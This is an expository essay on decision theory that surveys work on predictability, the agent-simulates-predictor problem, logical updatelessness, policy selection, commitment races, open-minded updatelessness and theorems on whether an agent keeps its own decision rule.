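Predicting an agent takes time, whether the agent or someone else does it. Philosophers began to argue about this after Scriven (1965) claimed, in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, that a person who wants to defeat predictions can always do so. Scriven's chooser works out the prediction for himself, so keeping it secret from him doesn't help, whereas Askell's Bob and Oldenquist's punched-card machine can defy a prediction only after someone gives it to them.

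Scriven sets three conditions. The chooser picks rationally among two or more options. He cares more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between the options. He also knows all the information she uses and can calculate what it implies before he must choose. Now suppose that her information is all true and implies that he will turn left. He draws the same conclusion and turns right, so her information implied something false. True information can't do that, so hers must not imply any prediction of his choice.

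Copying the prediction and defying it works every time, whereas if the chooser tosses a coin between two options, the predictor will still guess right half the time. The advantage shrinks as the number of options grows, because a random choice among ten makes the prediction wrong nine times out of ten. The chooser can also defy a third person who tries to predict both him and the predictor, if he knows what she knows and has a third option. With n options, he can defy up to n − 1 predictors at once.

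Scriven uses an experiment to answer the objection that a person would have to do what we predicted if we knew everything about him. A predictor guesses whether the person will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and the person turns the other way. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. The chance that none of ten guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so the person has almost certainly defied the best possible prediction at least once.

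He also compares his result to Gödel's theorem. Strengthening a formal system lets it prove new statements but always leaves others unprovable. Similarly, learning more about the chooser makes some new predictions possible, but a chooser who learns the same things can still avoid being predicted.

### Who has time to finish?

*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) points out that Scriven's argument needs a condition he never states. He gives the chooser enough time to calculate the prediction, but the predictor must have enough time too, because otherwise her failure shows only that she was too slow for this chooser. Lewis and Richardson assume that both have perfect knowledge and calculate without error. Even then, the time each needs depends on how much the other calculates, so it may be impossible for both to have enough.

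Suppose the chooser and the predictor can each foresee the other only by going through the other's calculation, which takes at least one step more than the calculation itself. If the chooser calculates for 1,000 steps, the predictor needs at least 1,001. The chooser then needs at least 1,002 to copy the predictor's calculation. No pair of numbers gives both enough steps. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that such a pair exists the Compatibility Premise. They see no reason to accept it, and they think the best reason to reject it is that it leads to Scriven's conclusion.

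They suspect that ordinary language hides the premise. For any chooser, there could be a predictor with enough time to predict him, and for any predictor, there could be a chooser with enough time to escape her. If we sum this up as "both can have enough time", it sounds as if both could have enough time against each other. Scriven wants a chooser whom no possible predictor could predict, but this doesn't follow, just as the fact that every number has a larger one doesn't imply that some number is larger than all the rest.

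Letting the chooser delay his choice until he has finished calculating doesn't help either. If he can have unlimited time, so can the predictor. If either of them ever finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, both calculate forever and the chooser never chooses.

The situation resembles Turing's halting proof, from which Nesov took his diagonal method. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes the resemblance and reports that the philosopher Victor Gijsbers argued in 2021 that it bears on the solution. Scriven's chooser corresponds to the program that does the opposite of what the universal predictor predicts, but Turing's proof has no time limit. If we add one, a predictor can always find out whether a program halts within N steps by running it for N steps. But a program with somewhat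 more than N steps can run any predictor limited to N steps and then do the opposite of what it predicts. A predictor with still more time can predict that program. Lewis and Richardson describe this same pattern, in which the side with more time succeeds.

In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) deny that speed is the issue. They require the predictor to write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time before the act, and they let the chooser see it. The predictor is then in the same position as the operator of Oldenquist's machine, who can't feed it a card with a true prediction however much she knows or calculates.

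An observer outside the universe could still predict what the predictor writes and what the chooser then does, because the chooser couldn't respond to the observer's prediction. Rummens and Cuypers therefore think the predictor's information may well imply the act, even though nobody the chooser could respond to can give the true prediction, and that Scriven was wrong to infer otherwise. They also doubt that a predictor who succeeds only by waiting until the chooser has no time left to react has really predicted the act.

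They are right about a prediction that the chooser sees, since doing the opposite takes almost no calculation. But in Scriven's original case, the chooser has to calculate the prediction himself before a deadline. Rummens and Cuypers ensure that he can defy it by stipulating that he is faster than the predictor, as Lewis and Richardson said he would have to be. Relative speed also matters in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor keeps her prediction hidden.

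### A strong agent and a weak predictor

Scriven's chooser gains by calculating more than the predictor. In Newcomb's problem, however, the agent wants the predictor to foresee that it will take one box, and extra computing power can make it lose the million. The standard example is Gary Drescher's problem, agent simulates predictor (ASP). The predictor has much less computing power than the agent, so she can't run its program. But she can reason about it in general terms, much as one can tell, without running a program that doubles whole numbers, that it will return an even number. The agent has enough power to run her entire calculation.

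Suppose the predictor searches all proofs up to some length for one showing that agent A takes one box. If she finds one, she puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and otherwise she leaves it empty. A also decides by searching for proofs, but its search is much longer. Both use sound formal systems.

1. Suppose the predictor finds a proof that A takes one box. She fills the box.
2. A retraces her search and proves that the box is full.
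3. A therefore proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and it takes both.
4. The predictor has then proved something false, which is impossible in a sound system. So she finds no such proof and leaves the box empty.
5. A retraces this search as well. It proves that taking one box yields nothing and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes both and gets $1,000.

In the usual problem, the agent takes one box because it connects each action with a different prediction. Here it has calculated the prediction directly, so the prediction is the same whichever action it considers. The two actions then differ only by the extra $1,000.

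An agent that stops early can do better. Suppose it decides after a short search that proves the opaque box is full if it takes one box and empty if it takes both. It hasn't had time to run the predictor, so it takes one box. If the search was short enough for the predictor to reason about, she can prove that the agent takes one box, and she fills the opaque box.

An agent that runs the predictor learns its prediction, much as an agent in the transparent version of the problem sees what is in the box. In both cases, the agent can still get the million if the predictor can tell in advance that it will take one box anyway. The payoffs in ASP therefore depend on what the agent does with the result of its calculation and on whether the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning.

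| How the agent decides | Can she prove it takes one box? | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stops early and takes one box | Yes | $1,000,000 |
| Calculates the prediction and takes whatever then pays more | No | $1,000 |
| Calculates the prediction and takes one box, for reasons too long for her to follow | No | $0 |
| Calculates the prediction but follows a simple rule of taking one box regardless | Yes | $1,000,000 |

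Computing the prediction harms the agent only if it uses the prediction or makes its own reasoning too complicated for the predictor. A reader of an early post on ASP asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any long proof would bring only $1,000. The reply was that the agent might well prove this, but the existing versions of UDT couldn't act on it. They take the action with the best proven payoff, and a theorem about which proofs to rely on doesn't identify an action to take. One way to fix this is for the agent to choose a policy for using computations before it runs them.

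### Is it fair to the agent?

Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's predictor by saying that she responds only to what the agent will do. That defense doesn't quite cover ASP, because two of the agents in the table calculate the prediction and take one box, yet one gets $1,000,000 and the other gets nothing. A decision theory that ranks only final actions can't distinguish these two agents.

Critics therefore put ASP in a different class from Newcomb's problem. It would clearly be unfair to pay an agent only if it chose the option that comes first in the alphabet, since a good decision theory has no reason to choose that way. In ASP, by contrast, the predictor rewards every method that she can show leads to taking one box, and penalizes only methods that lead elsewhere or are too hard for her to follow. The problem is fair to someone who designs an agent, because the designer can choose how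 long it calculates and what it does with the results. It is a less fair test of a theory that evaluates only final actions, because how the agent reaches its action also affects the result.

The version of ASP above doesn't assume that the predictor is always right, which answers another complaint, that ASP assumes a predictor who is too weak to predict the agent and yet predicts it correctly. She fills the box if she can prove that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty. She is therefore wrong about an agent that takes one box for reasons she can't follow.

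Being the better predictor is also a disadvantage in some two-player games. A reader of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* mentions Chicken, the drivers' game that gave the chicken rule its name. A driver who plays against God wins, because God foresees that the driver will keep going and has to swerve to avoid a crash. The driver can't foresee God's choice, so he can't adapt to it. The reader thinks the payoffs in this variant of the prisoner's dilemma are closer to Chicken than to the usual dilemma. Unlike in Chicken, though, a player who cooperates gets the same payoff whatever the other player does.

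Unlike the driver in Chicken, who profits at God's expense, the predictor in ASP gains nothing by leaving the box empty. She would fill it if she could prove the agent would take one box. The agent loses the million only because its own calculation leaves it with a reason to take both boxes.

### When the predictor runs the agent for a limited time

Slepnev also studied a simpler case, the limited predictor problem, in which the predictor runs the agent's program for N steps instead of looking for proofs. If the program finishes by then, the predictor uses its output as the prediction. Otherwise, the predictor assumes that the agent will take both boxes. The agent can get the million only by taking one box within N steps. A program that always takes one box does this easily, but Slepnev wanted an agent that could find the right action by itself, as his proof-searching agents do in other problems.

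His earlier agent with a provability oracle solves the problem if N is large enough. The oracle does all the difficult work and answers at once, so the agent itself runs for only a few steps. The predictor can also use the oracle when she runs the agent. If N is above the agent's limit, the formal system can prove that she will finish running it and predict correctly. The agent then finds that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box.

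Without an oracle, the agent has to search through proofs itself, and Slepnev found that no such search can solve every case. He had hoped to write a program that would succeed whenever N was above some threshold, but the search fails when N is algorithmically random, meaning that no formula or program much shorter than N describes it.

Suppose N is a random number with 100 binary digits, roughly 10^30. The predictor's program has to contain N, so it is at least about 100 bits long. A proof about what the world program U returns has to quote the predictor's program, so it is longer still. There are 2^100 texts of 100 bits, which is more than N. The predictor runs the agent for only N steps, so an agent that searches through texts in order of length will run out of steps before it reaches a useful proof.

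The same thing happens with a random N of any size. Raising the threshold gives the agent more time, but the time needed to find a proof grows at least as fast. Most numbers of any given length have no short description, so writing N takes about log N bits, and going through all texts of that length takes about N steps.

### An agent that counts its own steps

The obstacle disappears if N is enormous but has a short description, such as 10^(10^(10^2000)). For these cases, Slepnev designed an agent that accounts for its own running time. It searches through proofs of increasing length L for statements of the form "if A returns a, and does so in fewer than g(L) steps, then U returns u", where g(L) is an upper limit the agent can calculate on its total running time if it stops at length L.

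Including the running time in the statement makes the useful proof easier to find. If A returns 1 within N steps, the predictor finishes running it and fills the box, so U returns 1,000,000. One can prove this from the code of U alone. To prove the simpler statement "if A returns 1, then U returns 1,000,000", one must also show that A finishes within N steps. A reader doubted that the statement needed to include the running time, since any proof of the simpler statement would cover it anyway. Slepnev thought this might be right but couldn't see a short proof of the simpler statement, and the reader later agreed that it wasn't obvious one existed.

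The agent succeeds whenever N is greater than g(L), where L is the length of the intended proof. In Slepnev's example, part of the search extends to proofs of length 10^L, so g(L) grows as a double exponential. If L is 1,000 and the proofs use an alphabet of 30 symbols, the agent has to check roughly 30^(10^1000) texts. The N above is far greater, although the formula for N takes up fewer than 20 of the proof's 1,000 symbols.

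When the agent acts on a theorem of this form, it returns 1 before the limit, which makes both parts of the theorem's condition true. It therefore treats its running time as something it controls, as Slepnev's first agent treated its returned value. Slepnev suggests that programs could control their memory use in the same way, or decide to waste time or run for an even number of steps if that led to a better outcome.

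The limited predictor problem doesn't require so much flexibility, because the payoff depends only on the action and the running time, and giving the same answer sooner never lowers it. Slepnev's agent is meant for problems of this kind, which include Newcomb's problem in its usual form. ASP is harder because the predictor has to find a short proof of what the agent will do, so it isn't enough for the agent to finish quickly.

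### More computing time or stronger axioms

The agent in ASP can calculate everything the predictor calculates, but the predictor may still know things that the agent can't prove. Patrick LaVictoire separated these two advantages in a pair of models. One player searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic without limit. The other searches only proofs of length up to N, but uses the stronger axioms of ZFC, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent works down through the payoffs as modal UDT does, starting with $1,001,000. The predictor fills the box if she proves that the agent takes one box.

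The agent takes one box if it has the stronger axioms and the limited search.

1. Because the agent's search is limited, it always stops, and a record of its run is a proof in Peano arithmetic of what it returns. The predictor searches without limit, so she will find a proof of the agent's action.
2. ZFC can prove this. It can also prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, so it proves that the agent takes one box exactly when the predictor proves that it does.
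3. The proof in ZFC is short, because it only has to mention N and doesn't have to retrace the agent's run. If N is a million, writing it takes seven digits. The agent therefore finds the proof.
4. It now proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. It can't prove that either action yields $1,001,000, because it would act on such a theorem and make it false. So it takes one box, and the predictor, who has found the record of its run, fills the box.

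If the agent and the predictor swap formal systems and search limits, the agent can search all proofs in Peano arithmetic, which would take a provability oracle, and the predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to length N. Her search now always stops, so Peano arithmetic can prove what she does by retracing it. If she fills the box, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and takes both. If she leaves it empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds nothing better, and again takes both. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both, which covers the two cases without running the agent. The predictor finds that proof and leaves the box empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

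One reader observed that the agent's system can't prove that the predictor's system is consistent, and that an agent that doesn't know whether it can trust the predictor might be right to take both boxes. But the reader still found the result worrying, because the agent proves that taking one box would yield nothing, has no proof that it would yield $1,000,000, and so ends up with the worse outcome. One could have blamed a spurious counterfactual if the agent had proofs of both, or a lack of information if it had neither.

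LaVictoire's models change the axioms and the search limits together, so they don't directly show which change costs the agent the million. But we can repeat the argument with stronger axioms for the losing agent. Suppose its system is sound and it can retrace the predictor's limited search. If the box were full, the agent would prove that it was and take both boxes. The predictor's proof that the agent takes one box would then be false, so no such proof exists and the box stays empty. Stronger axioms therefore don't help an agent that can run the predictor to the end and acts on the result. In the model where the agent wins, its search is too short to do this, and its axioms let it prove the connection between the predictor's prediction and its own action.

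### Keeping the prediction out of the agent's reach

A powerful agent could also limit what it works out about the predictor. With the finite diagonal step, an agent contradicts any proof about its own action that it finds within a fixed number of steps. Nesov's post on this step proposes doing the same with proofs about the prediction. He argues that just as an agent has to consider several possible actions in order to choose, it has to leave several outcomes open, or the comparison will be trivial. In ASP, the agent should therefore keep the predictor's output unpredictable to itself.

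For this purpose, he assumes that the predictor predicts one-boxing if she finds a proof that the agent takes one box, and predicts two-boxing otherwise. Her predictions of one-boxing are therefore always true. The agent searches for M steps for a proof that she predicts one-boxing, and takes both boxes if it finds one. Such a proof would imply that the agent takes one box, but the agent would then take both, so its system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do this, so the agent doesn't find a proof within M steps.

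The agent may still find a proof that the weak predictor predicts one-boxing *if* the agent takes one box, which is enough reason for it to take one box. Nesov hopes the agent will then be simple enough for the predictor to analyze, so that she can prove it takes one box and fill the opaque box.

Slepnev asked whether the predictor would predict two-boxing if the agent takes both boxes whenever it foresees a prediction of one-boxing. Nesov answered that the agent does this only if it proves within its first M steps that the predictor will predict one-boxing. The predictor can still predict one-boxing as long as the agent doesn't find such a proof in those steps.

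Wei Dai wasn't satisfied. If the predictor does predict one-boxing, a record of its calculation proves it, and the length of this proof is proportional to the predictor's running time. An agent that searches all proofs up to a sufficient length is bound to find it. He didn't see how the threat could prevent this except by changing the prediction. Nesov replied that the agent never searches that far, because it finds the conditional proof early and acts on it, using far fewer steps than running the predictor would take. M is very small compared with how far the agent could search if it kept going.

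This reply answers the objection, but the agent gives up its advantage in computing power. The agent succeeds for the same reason as the one that stops early. The threat prevents a premature proof about the prediction in the first M steps, and the agent decides before it reaches the long proof. Success then depends on whether the agent can find the conditional proof quickly enough and whether the predictor can find a proof about the agent within her own limit. Nesov hasn't shown either, and he lists a formal proof that both the agent and the predictor settle on one-boxing as an open problem.

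Wei Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world were predictors that it should avoid predicting. A description of the world doesn't label them, and he thought this could defeat the whole approach. Nesov agreed that he hadn't given a complete decision procedure. He suggested that an agent might try to gain control, in his sense of the word, over as many facts as possible, whether or not they concerned predictors. He left open whether an agent could keep so many facts unpredictable without losing the conditional predictions it needs in order to choose.

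## When should the policy be fixed, and will the agent keep to it?

In agent simulates predictor (ASP), an agent that can retrace a weaker predictor's whole calculation does better if it decides before doing so. It can think a little, settle how it will respond to whatever it works out later, and then use the rest of its computing time. This approach is called logical updatelessness. When comparing policies, UDT in its original form ignores what the agent has observed, and a logically updateless agent also ignores the results of some computations it has made or could make.

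A variant of counterfactual mugging shows why an agent might want this. Omega replaces the coin toss with a binary digit of π that the agent hasn't computed, with 0 counting as tails. If the agent gives each value a probability of one half, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as before. If it has already computed the digit and found a 0, the same policy is worth −$100, so it refuses. An agent that always computes the digit first will therefore never collect the $10,000, because Omega predicts that it would refuse to pay on a 0.

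Deciding early is also risky, since an agent that has hardly thought may choose a bad policy. A reply in *Looking for Recommendations RE UDT vs. bounded computation / meta-reasoning / opportunity cost?* describes the main problem as a trade-off between thinking longer to decide better and thinking less to keep more logical control over the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent might adopt the policy of predicting the other player's move and then making the same move. The other player's best response is to cooperate. The agent needs some thought to come up with this policy, but if it already knows what the other player will do, it sees no reason to adopt it.

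### An early state chooses for a later one

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, writing as abramdemski, 2017) makes the idea precise with a logical inductor, a market whose prices serve as probabilities for mathematical statements. The agent has time to run the market to stage n, but it first pauses at a much earlier stage, f(n), to consider a list of policies. Each policy is a program that takes the prices at stage n and returns an action. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the early prices, then runs the market to stage n and applies that policy. Demski suggests log n as one choice for f(n), which is about 14 for the natural logarithm when n is a million.

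The list can include the policy of taking whichever action looks best at stage n, so the early state can leave the decision entirely to the later one. It can also include the policy of taking one box regardless of the later prices. The agent explores by occasionally picking a policy at random, which is enough for it to settle on the ten in the 5-and-10 problem.

At stage f(n), a statement that mentions n may be too long for the market to have priced it, so the agent estimates how well each policy would do in a problem of unknown size x, given that f(x) is the current stage. The chosen policy responds to the actual n later. The list of policies must grow slowly, because an agent that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can identify the policies near the top and profit by betting against all of them, which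 corrects the prices. Demski thinks a suitable rate of growth exists but doesn't calculate it.

In his version of ASP, the predictor runs the same kind of market to a stage between f(n) and n. Suppose the agent chooses its policy at stage 10, the predictor stops at stage 100, and the agent goes on to stage 1,000. The predictor fills the opaque box if she thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take only that box.

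1. At stage 10, the agent can't yet tell what the predictor will conclude. If its early beliefs are sensible, it expects her prediction to match the policy it selects.
2. It therefore values a policy of taking one box at $1,000,000 and a policy of taking both at $1,000, and selects the first.
3. By stage 100, the predictor has had time to retrace this choice. She is confident that the agent will take one box, so she fills it.
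4. By stage 1,000, the agent has calculated her prediction and knows that the box is full. Its policy is still to take one box, and it leaves with $1,000,000.

The best policy depends on how the predictor responds to probabilities. If she puts in the million only when she is at least 95% confident that the agent will take one box, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and both boxes otherwise, which earns almost $50 more on average than always taking one. If she puts in an amount proportional to her confidence, an agent that takes one box with probability p averages 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p) dollars, so it should always take one. These results hold only in the long run. If the agent settles on one choice, the predictor's forecasts eventually become accurate, but neither market is guaranteed to be accurate at stage 10 or 100.

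### Too early and too late

A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. If at stage 10 the richest trader is betting that the predictor fills the box for agents that take both boxes, the agent selects two-boxing. At stage 1,000 it understands the problem much better, but it still follows the policy it selected at stage 10 and gets $1,000.

The agent can also choose its policy too late. If it waits until stage 500, it has already worked out what the predictor concluded at stage 100, so it selects two-boxing. The predictor can't compute a choice made at stage 500, but she can learn from similar cases that such agents take both boxes, so the agent again gets $1,000.

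Sometimes an agent cannot choose a policy early enough. Demski imagines a creator who examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers, which the agent dislikes doing. Suppose existing is worth 10 to the agent and planting reduces that value by 3. Before the agent knows whether it exists, planting is worth 7 and refusing is worth 0. Once it knows that it exists, refusing is worth 10. If the agent's starting axioms describe it, or if it starts with sensory data, it may be able to infer that it exists before it can choose any policy.

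Policy selection fails on Troll Bridge for any f(n) that keeps growing. If the troll punishes exploration, the early state eventually finds the proof against crossing, and from then on selects policies that don't cross. Demski only sketches this argument, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. He asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial money wanted the agent to cross. Demski replied that, in a market where proven statements jump to probability 1, a proof against crossing would ruin that trader at once. But he agreed that someone should check the argument more thoroughly.

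### Is there a right moment?

A slower-growing f(n) lets the agent handle counterfactual muggings that use easier-to-compute digits, because it selects its policy before computing them. But the agent also takes longer to arrive at reasonable policies. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, and he calls policy selection a "dirty hack" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f(n).

Readers of his post suggested ways around this. Stuart Armstrong proposed that the agent look for muggings and cases of ASP at the beginning and decide at once how to handle them. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs aren't good enough for it to recognize such cases. Richard Ngo suggested another level of choice, with the market at stage f(f(n)) deciding how to use stage f(n), which decides how to use stage n. Demski preferred to look for a way to respect human intuitions about what an agent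 should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may base its actions on possibilities that people consider unreal, while one that ignores too little may miss opportunities to cooperate.

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, replied to Ngo in the comments on the same post. Extra levels protect the agent better from learning something too soon, but they also leave more decisions to a very early and foolish state. Soto argues that no general method can avoid both dangers. An agent may decide before it has updated on enough information, or after it has updated on too much. To choose the right time, it would have to know which information to use. It could know this by thinking for a long time, which means updating on the information, or by happening to start with the right prior.

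An agent can't have both the full value of information and the full strategic benefit of ignoring it, even if it learns everything first and then decides what to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, other agents can no longer count on it to ignore the information. Otherwise, the agent has in effect chosen its policy beforehand.

An updateless agent can still learn facts. Its policy can have it use a digit of π to answer a quiz question but disregard the same digit when Omega asks for money, so it loses nothing by knowing the digit. Soto's argument applies when the agent, in its early state, can't tell which use of the information will serve it better.

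An example from Demski and colleagues shows that whether an agent should use its evidence can depend on how Omega reasons, even when the evidence is the same. Omega tosses a biased coin, and every possible bias is equally likely. It asks for $10 on heads and pays $100 on tails if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss that counts, the agent watches some practice tosses. If Omega considers what the agent would do after seeing these particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay unless the probability of heads is above 10/11, where the expected cost exceeds the expected gain. But suppose Omega instead considers everything the agent might have seen, and pays out on tails with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying. The agent should then pay regardless of what the practice tosses showed.

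Some agreements also benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty. Two farmers who don't know whose field will flood can gain by agreeing to share the loss, but once they know, the one with the dry field has no reason to agree. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) makes this point about some deals over the long-term consequences of advanced AI. This is a reason to make those deals before anyone has had time to reflect seriously.

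### Racing to commit

Choosing when to fix the policy is harder when several agents are trying to influence one another. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that act only on expected consequences. They threaten anyone likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. In Chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other can only swerve or crash. A driver comes first if the other learns of the commitment before choosing, regardless of who acted earlier by the clock. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so these agents have an incentive to do it as soon as they can.

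Suppose a driver loses nothing if only the other swerves, 1 by swerving while the other drives on, and 10 in a crash. A driver who thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already committed expects to lose 0.5 by committing, which is better than losing 1 by swerving. If both drivers reason this way, both commit and each loses 10.

Kokotajlo argues that intelligence may not protect agents from this, because the race pushes them to commit before they are wise enough to foresee the danger and choose better commitments. All of them would benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each can gain by committing before the others. Even a commitment that sounds reasonable can end badly. For example, two agents might each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, then discover that they define fairness slightly differently. Kokotajlo isn't certain that these races are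 a serious problem in practice. He also recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't actually commit to anything.

### Would an updateless agent want to change its mind?

An agent that updates can come to regret a plan it was right to make. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, for example, the agent has no reason to drink the toxin once the million is in the bank. An updateless agent uses the same prior beliefs to compare policies before and after the money arrives. If drinking belonged to the best policy at midnight, it still does the next afternoon, so the agent has no motive to revise. This is the usual argument for expecting such an agent to keep to its policy, but it assumes that the earlier self foresaw every situation the agent might meet and judged them all sensibly.

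In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski tests this assumption with a repeated mugging. A coin lands tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. The agent pays, and Omega returns every week, forever, with the same request about the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have brought $10,000 every week instead. Judged by the agent's prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent keeps paying. After 100 weeks it has lost $10,000 for the sake of a possibility it has long known is not real.

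An odd possibility in the prior can also make the agent refuse to pay Omega. Demski imagines an agent whose prior includes Lizard World, where lizards reward it for having a policy of acting like an agent that updates. If the agent gave this world a prior probability of 1%, a reward of $500,000 there would be worth $5,000 in expectation. Paying Omega on Earth is worth 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. The agent therefore refuses, even if everything it has seen since shows that it lives on Earth. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a complicated world, and a broad prior will contain many possibilities like this one.

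Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning, under which the agent updates its prior on its earliest observations, and the number of observations included grows without limit. The agent can remain updateless about recent events but eventually takes every fact into account, so it would stop paying Omega for the old toss. Demski doesn't fully endorse the condition. An imaginary critic in his post objects that any updating gives an agent a motive to bind itself beforehand, and that an updateless agent passes up a local gain only when its prior supplies a good reason. Demski answers that such a reason is good only if the prior is good.

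Demski doubts that agents can just trust their priors, because they may not know which prior they endorse. Suppose designers want an AI system to use human prior beliefs and have narrowed these down to two candidates. If acting on the wrong candidate would be disastrous, the system should find out which is right instead of acting forever on an even mixture of the two. Demski thinks people are in much the same position with their own priors, so they too should revise them as they learn which is correct. Someone could therefore have reason to depart from an earlier policy without giving up the updateless view altogether.

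### Situations that the earlier self never imagined

A prior can also omit a possibility entirely. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), distinguish two ways an agent can respond. A closed-minded agent continues with its old policy. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the best policy still available, as judged by that prior.

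Their example is a game of Chicken, with the same losses as before, in which Alice plays against someone who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice's policy is to dare whatever happens, and she expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve. The predictor dares anyway. It occurs to Alice only now that some predictors might be crazy and dare no matter what she does.

Let c be the probability that Alice now thinks she should have assigned, at the start, to the predictor being crazy. If her policy is always to dare, she loses nothing against a normal predictor and 10 against a crazy one, so she expects to lose 10c. If her policy is to swerve when the predictor dares, both kinds of predictor dare and she loses 1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if c is above one tenth.

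She still isn't updating in the ordinary way. Suppose c is one twentieth. The expected loss from always daring is then 0.5, so Alice dares. If she sees the predictor dare too, it must be crazy, because a normal predictor would have foreseen her choice and swerved. She dares anyway and crashes, whereas an agent that updated on the predictor's move would have swerved. Considering the new possibility corrects an omission in Alice's prior, but she may still have to accept a loss that an updating agent could foresee.

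Other agents can take advantage of her open-mindedness. If c is above one tenth, a normal predictor can dare, knowing that this will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve. She then loses 1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing against the same opponent. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps the old policy whenever revising it would let others exploit the agent. They show that an agent can't always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best by its revised prior. They prefer the version that is sometimes exploitable, since the alternative requires Alice to follow a policy she now considers a mistake.

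An open-minded agent may also have reasons to close its mind. Macé and colleagues mention that open-mindedness may take more computation, that the agent may fear acquiring beliefs it doesn't now endorse, and that a closed-minded agent may be easier for others to simulate. Being easier to simulate would matter in ASP, where the predictor rewards only agents whose reasoning she can follow.

A variant known as UDT1.01 addresses whose beliefs the agent should use when its earlier and later selves disagree. The agent uses its current beliefs to evaluate an action's effects on the future. To evaluate effects on an earlier event, such as a prediction, it uses the beliefs of the earlier self that expected the action to affect that event. To evaluate effects on other possible situations, it uses the beliefs of the latest self that didn't yet know which situation it would be in. In counterfactual mugging,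 that is the self just before the coin lands. A still earlier self would have preferred to wait and decide with more information. The agent can also break an old commitment if the present stakes turn out to be much higher than its earlier self expected.

The case for waiting assumes that an action is worth no more when the agent commits to it now than when its later self chooses it. The assumption fails if an opponent can see a commitment made now but isn't capable enough to predict the later self's choice. The weak predictor in ASP is such an opponent, so UDT1.01 needs a separate correction for the added value of committing early.

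### When an agent keeps its own decision rule

In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would want to keep its own decision rule. The following year, Demski and colleagues published several, which they describe as mathematical sketches. In their terms, a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. Their model lets an agent modify itself by taking an action that forces it to respond in a particular way to certain observations. For example, a robot might alter its circuits with a soldering iron. Each such action has a harmless imitation, in which the robot makes the same movements but changes nothing.

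Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that selects a whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's expected utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behavior without it. The two have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that makes all its decisions in one step never has to trust a later self. They want results that obey the Vingean Principle, which requires that an agent be able to trust a later self whose exact actions it can't predict.

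UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, comes closer because it chooses a response to each observation separately. As we saw with the coin and the requests for $10 or $20, such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself, which would give it a reason to become a UDT 1.1 agent. The second theorem rules this out by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good when the agent considers it alone. Under this assumption and the earlier one about behavior, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself either. But the agent trusts its decisions here only because the theorem assumes that it already rates them highly.

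In a third theorem, the agent has to reason about its own decision rule. Each self-modification can force the agent's response to only one other observation, and cannot force any further modification.

1. Forcing a later response is worth the same as making no modification and giving that response anyway.
2. This is worth no more than giving the best possible response to the later observation.
3. The agent knows that it will choose its later response by UDT 1.0, and it expects this rule to do at least as well as the best response.
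4. So it expects to do at least as well if it leaves the later choice to the rule.

The agent doesn't need to know which response it will choose. But the third step requires two strong assumptions. The first is that the response the agent picks by considering only the later observation is also the best one in combination with its present action. The second is that the agent already estimates the value of its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it, and admit that this assumption nearly violates the Vingean Principle.

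The theorems show only that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, so it might still do so when it is indifferent. They also assume a fixed prior, so they don't cover an agent that discovers a possibility its prior left out. They don't cover ASP either, because they assume that only behavior matters, and in ASP an agent can lose the million just by reasoning in too complicated a way. Before the prediction, such an agent would gain by rewriting itself into a simpler one that behaves the same way.

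Demski and colleagues think the main unsolved case is an agent that is still computing. They want it to treat its early beliefs as UDT treats a prior, but to act as if it had updated whenever that helps. To do this, it has to compare policies across all the beliefs it might later reach. But suppose a logical inductor has prices for 1,000 statements today. A statement listing all its prices for tomorrow would be much longer than any of those 1,000, so the market has no meaningful price for it yet.

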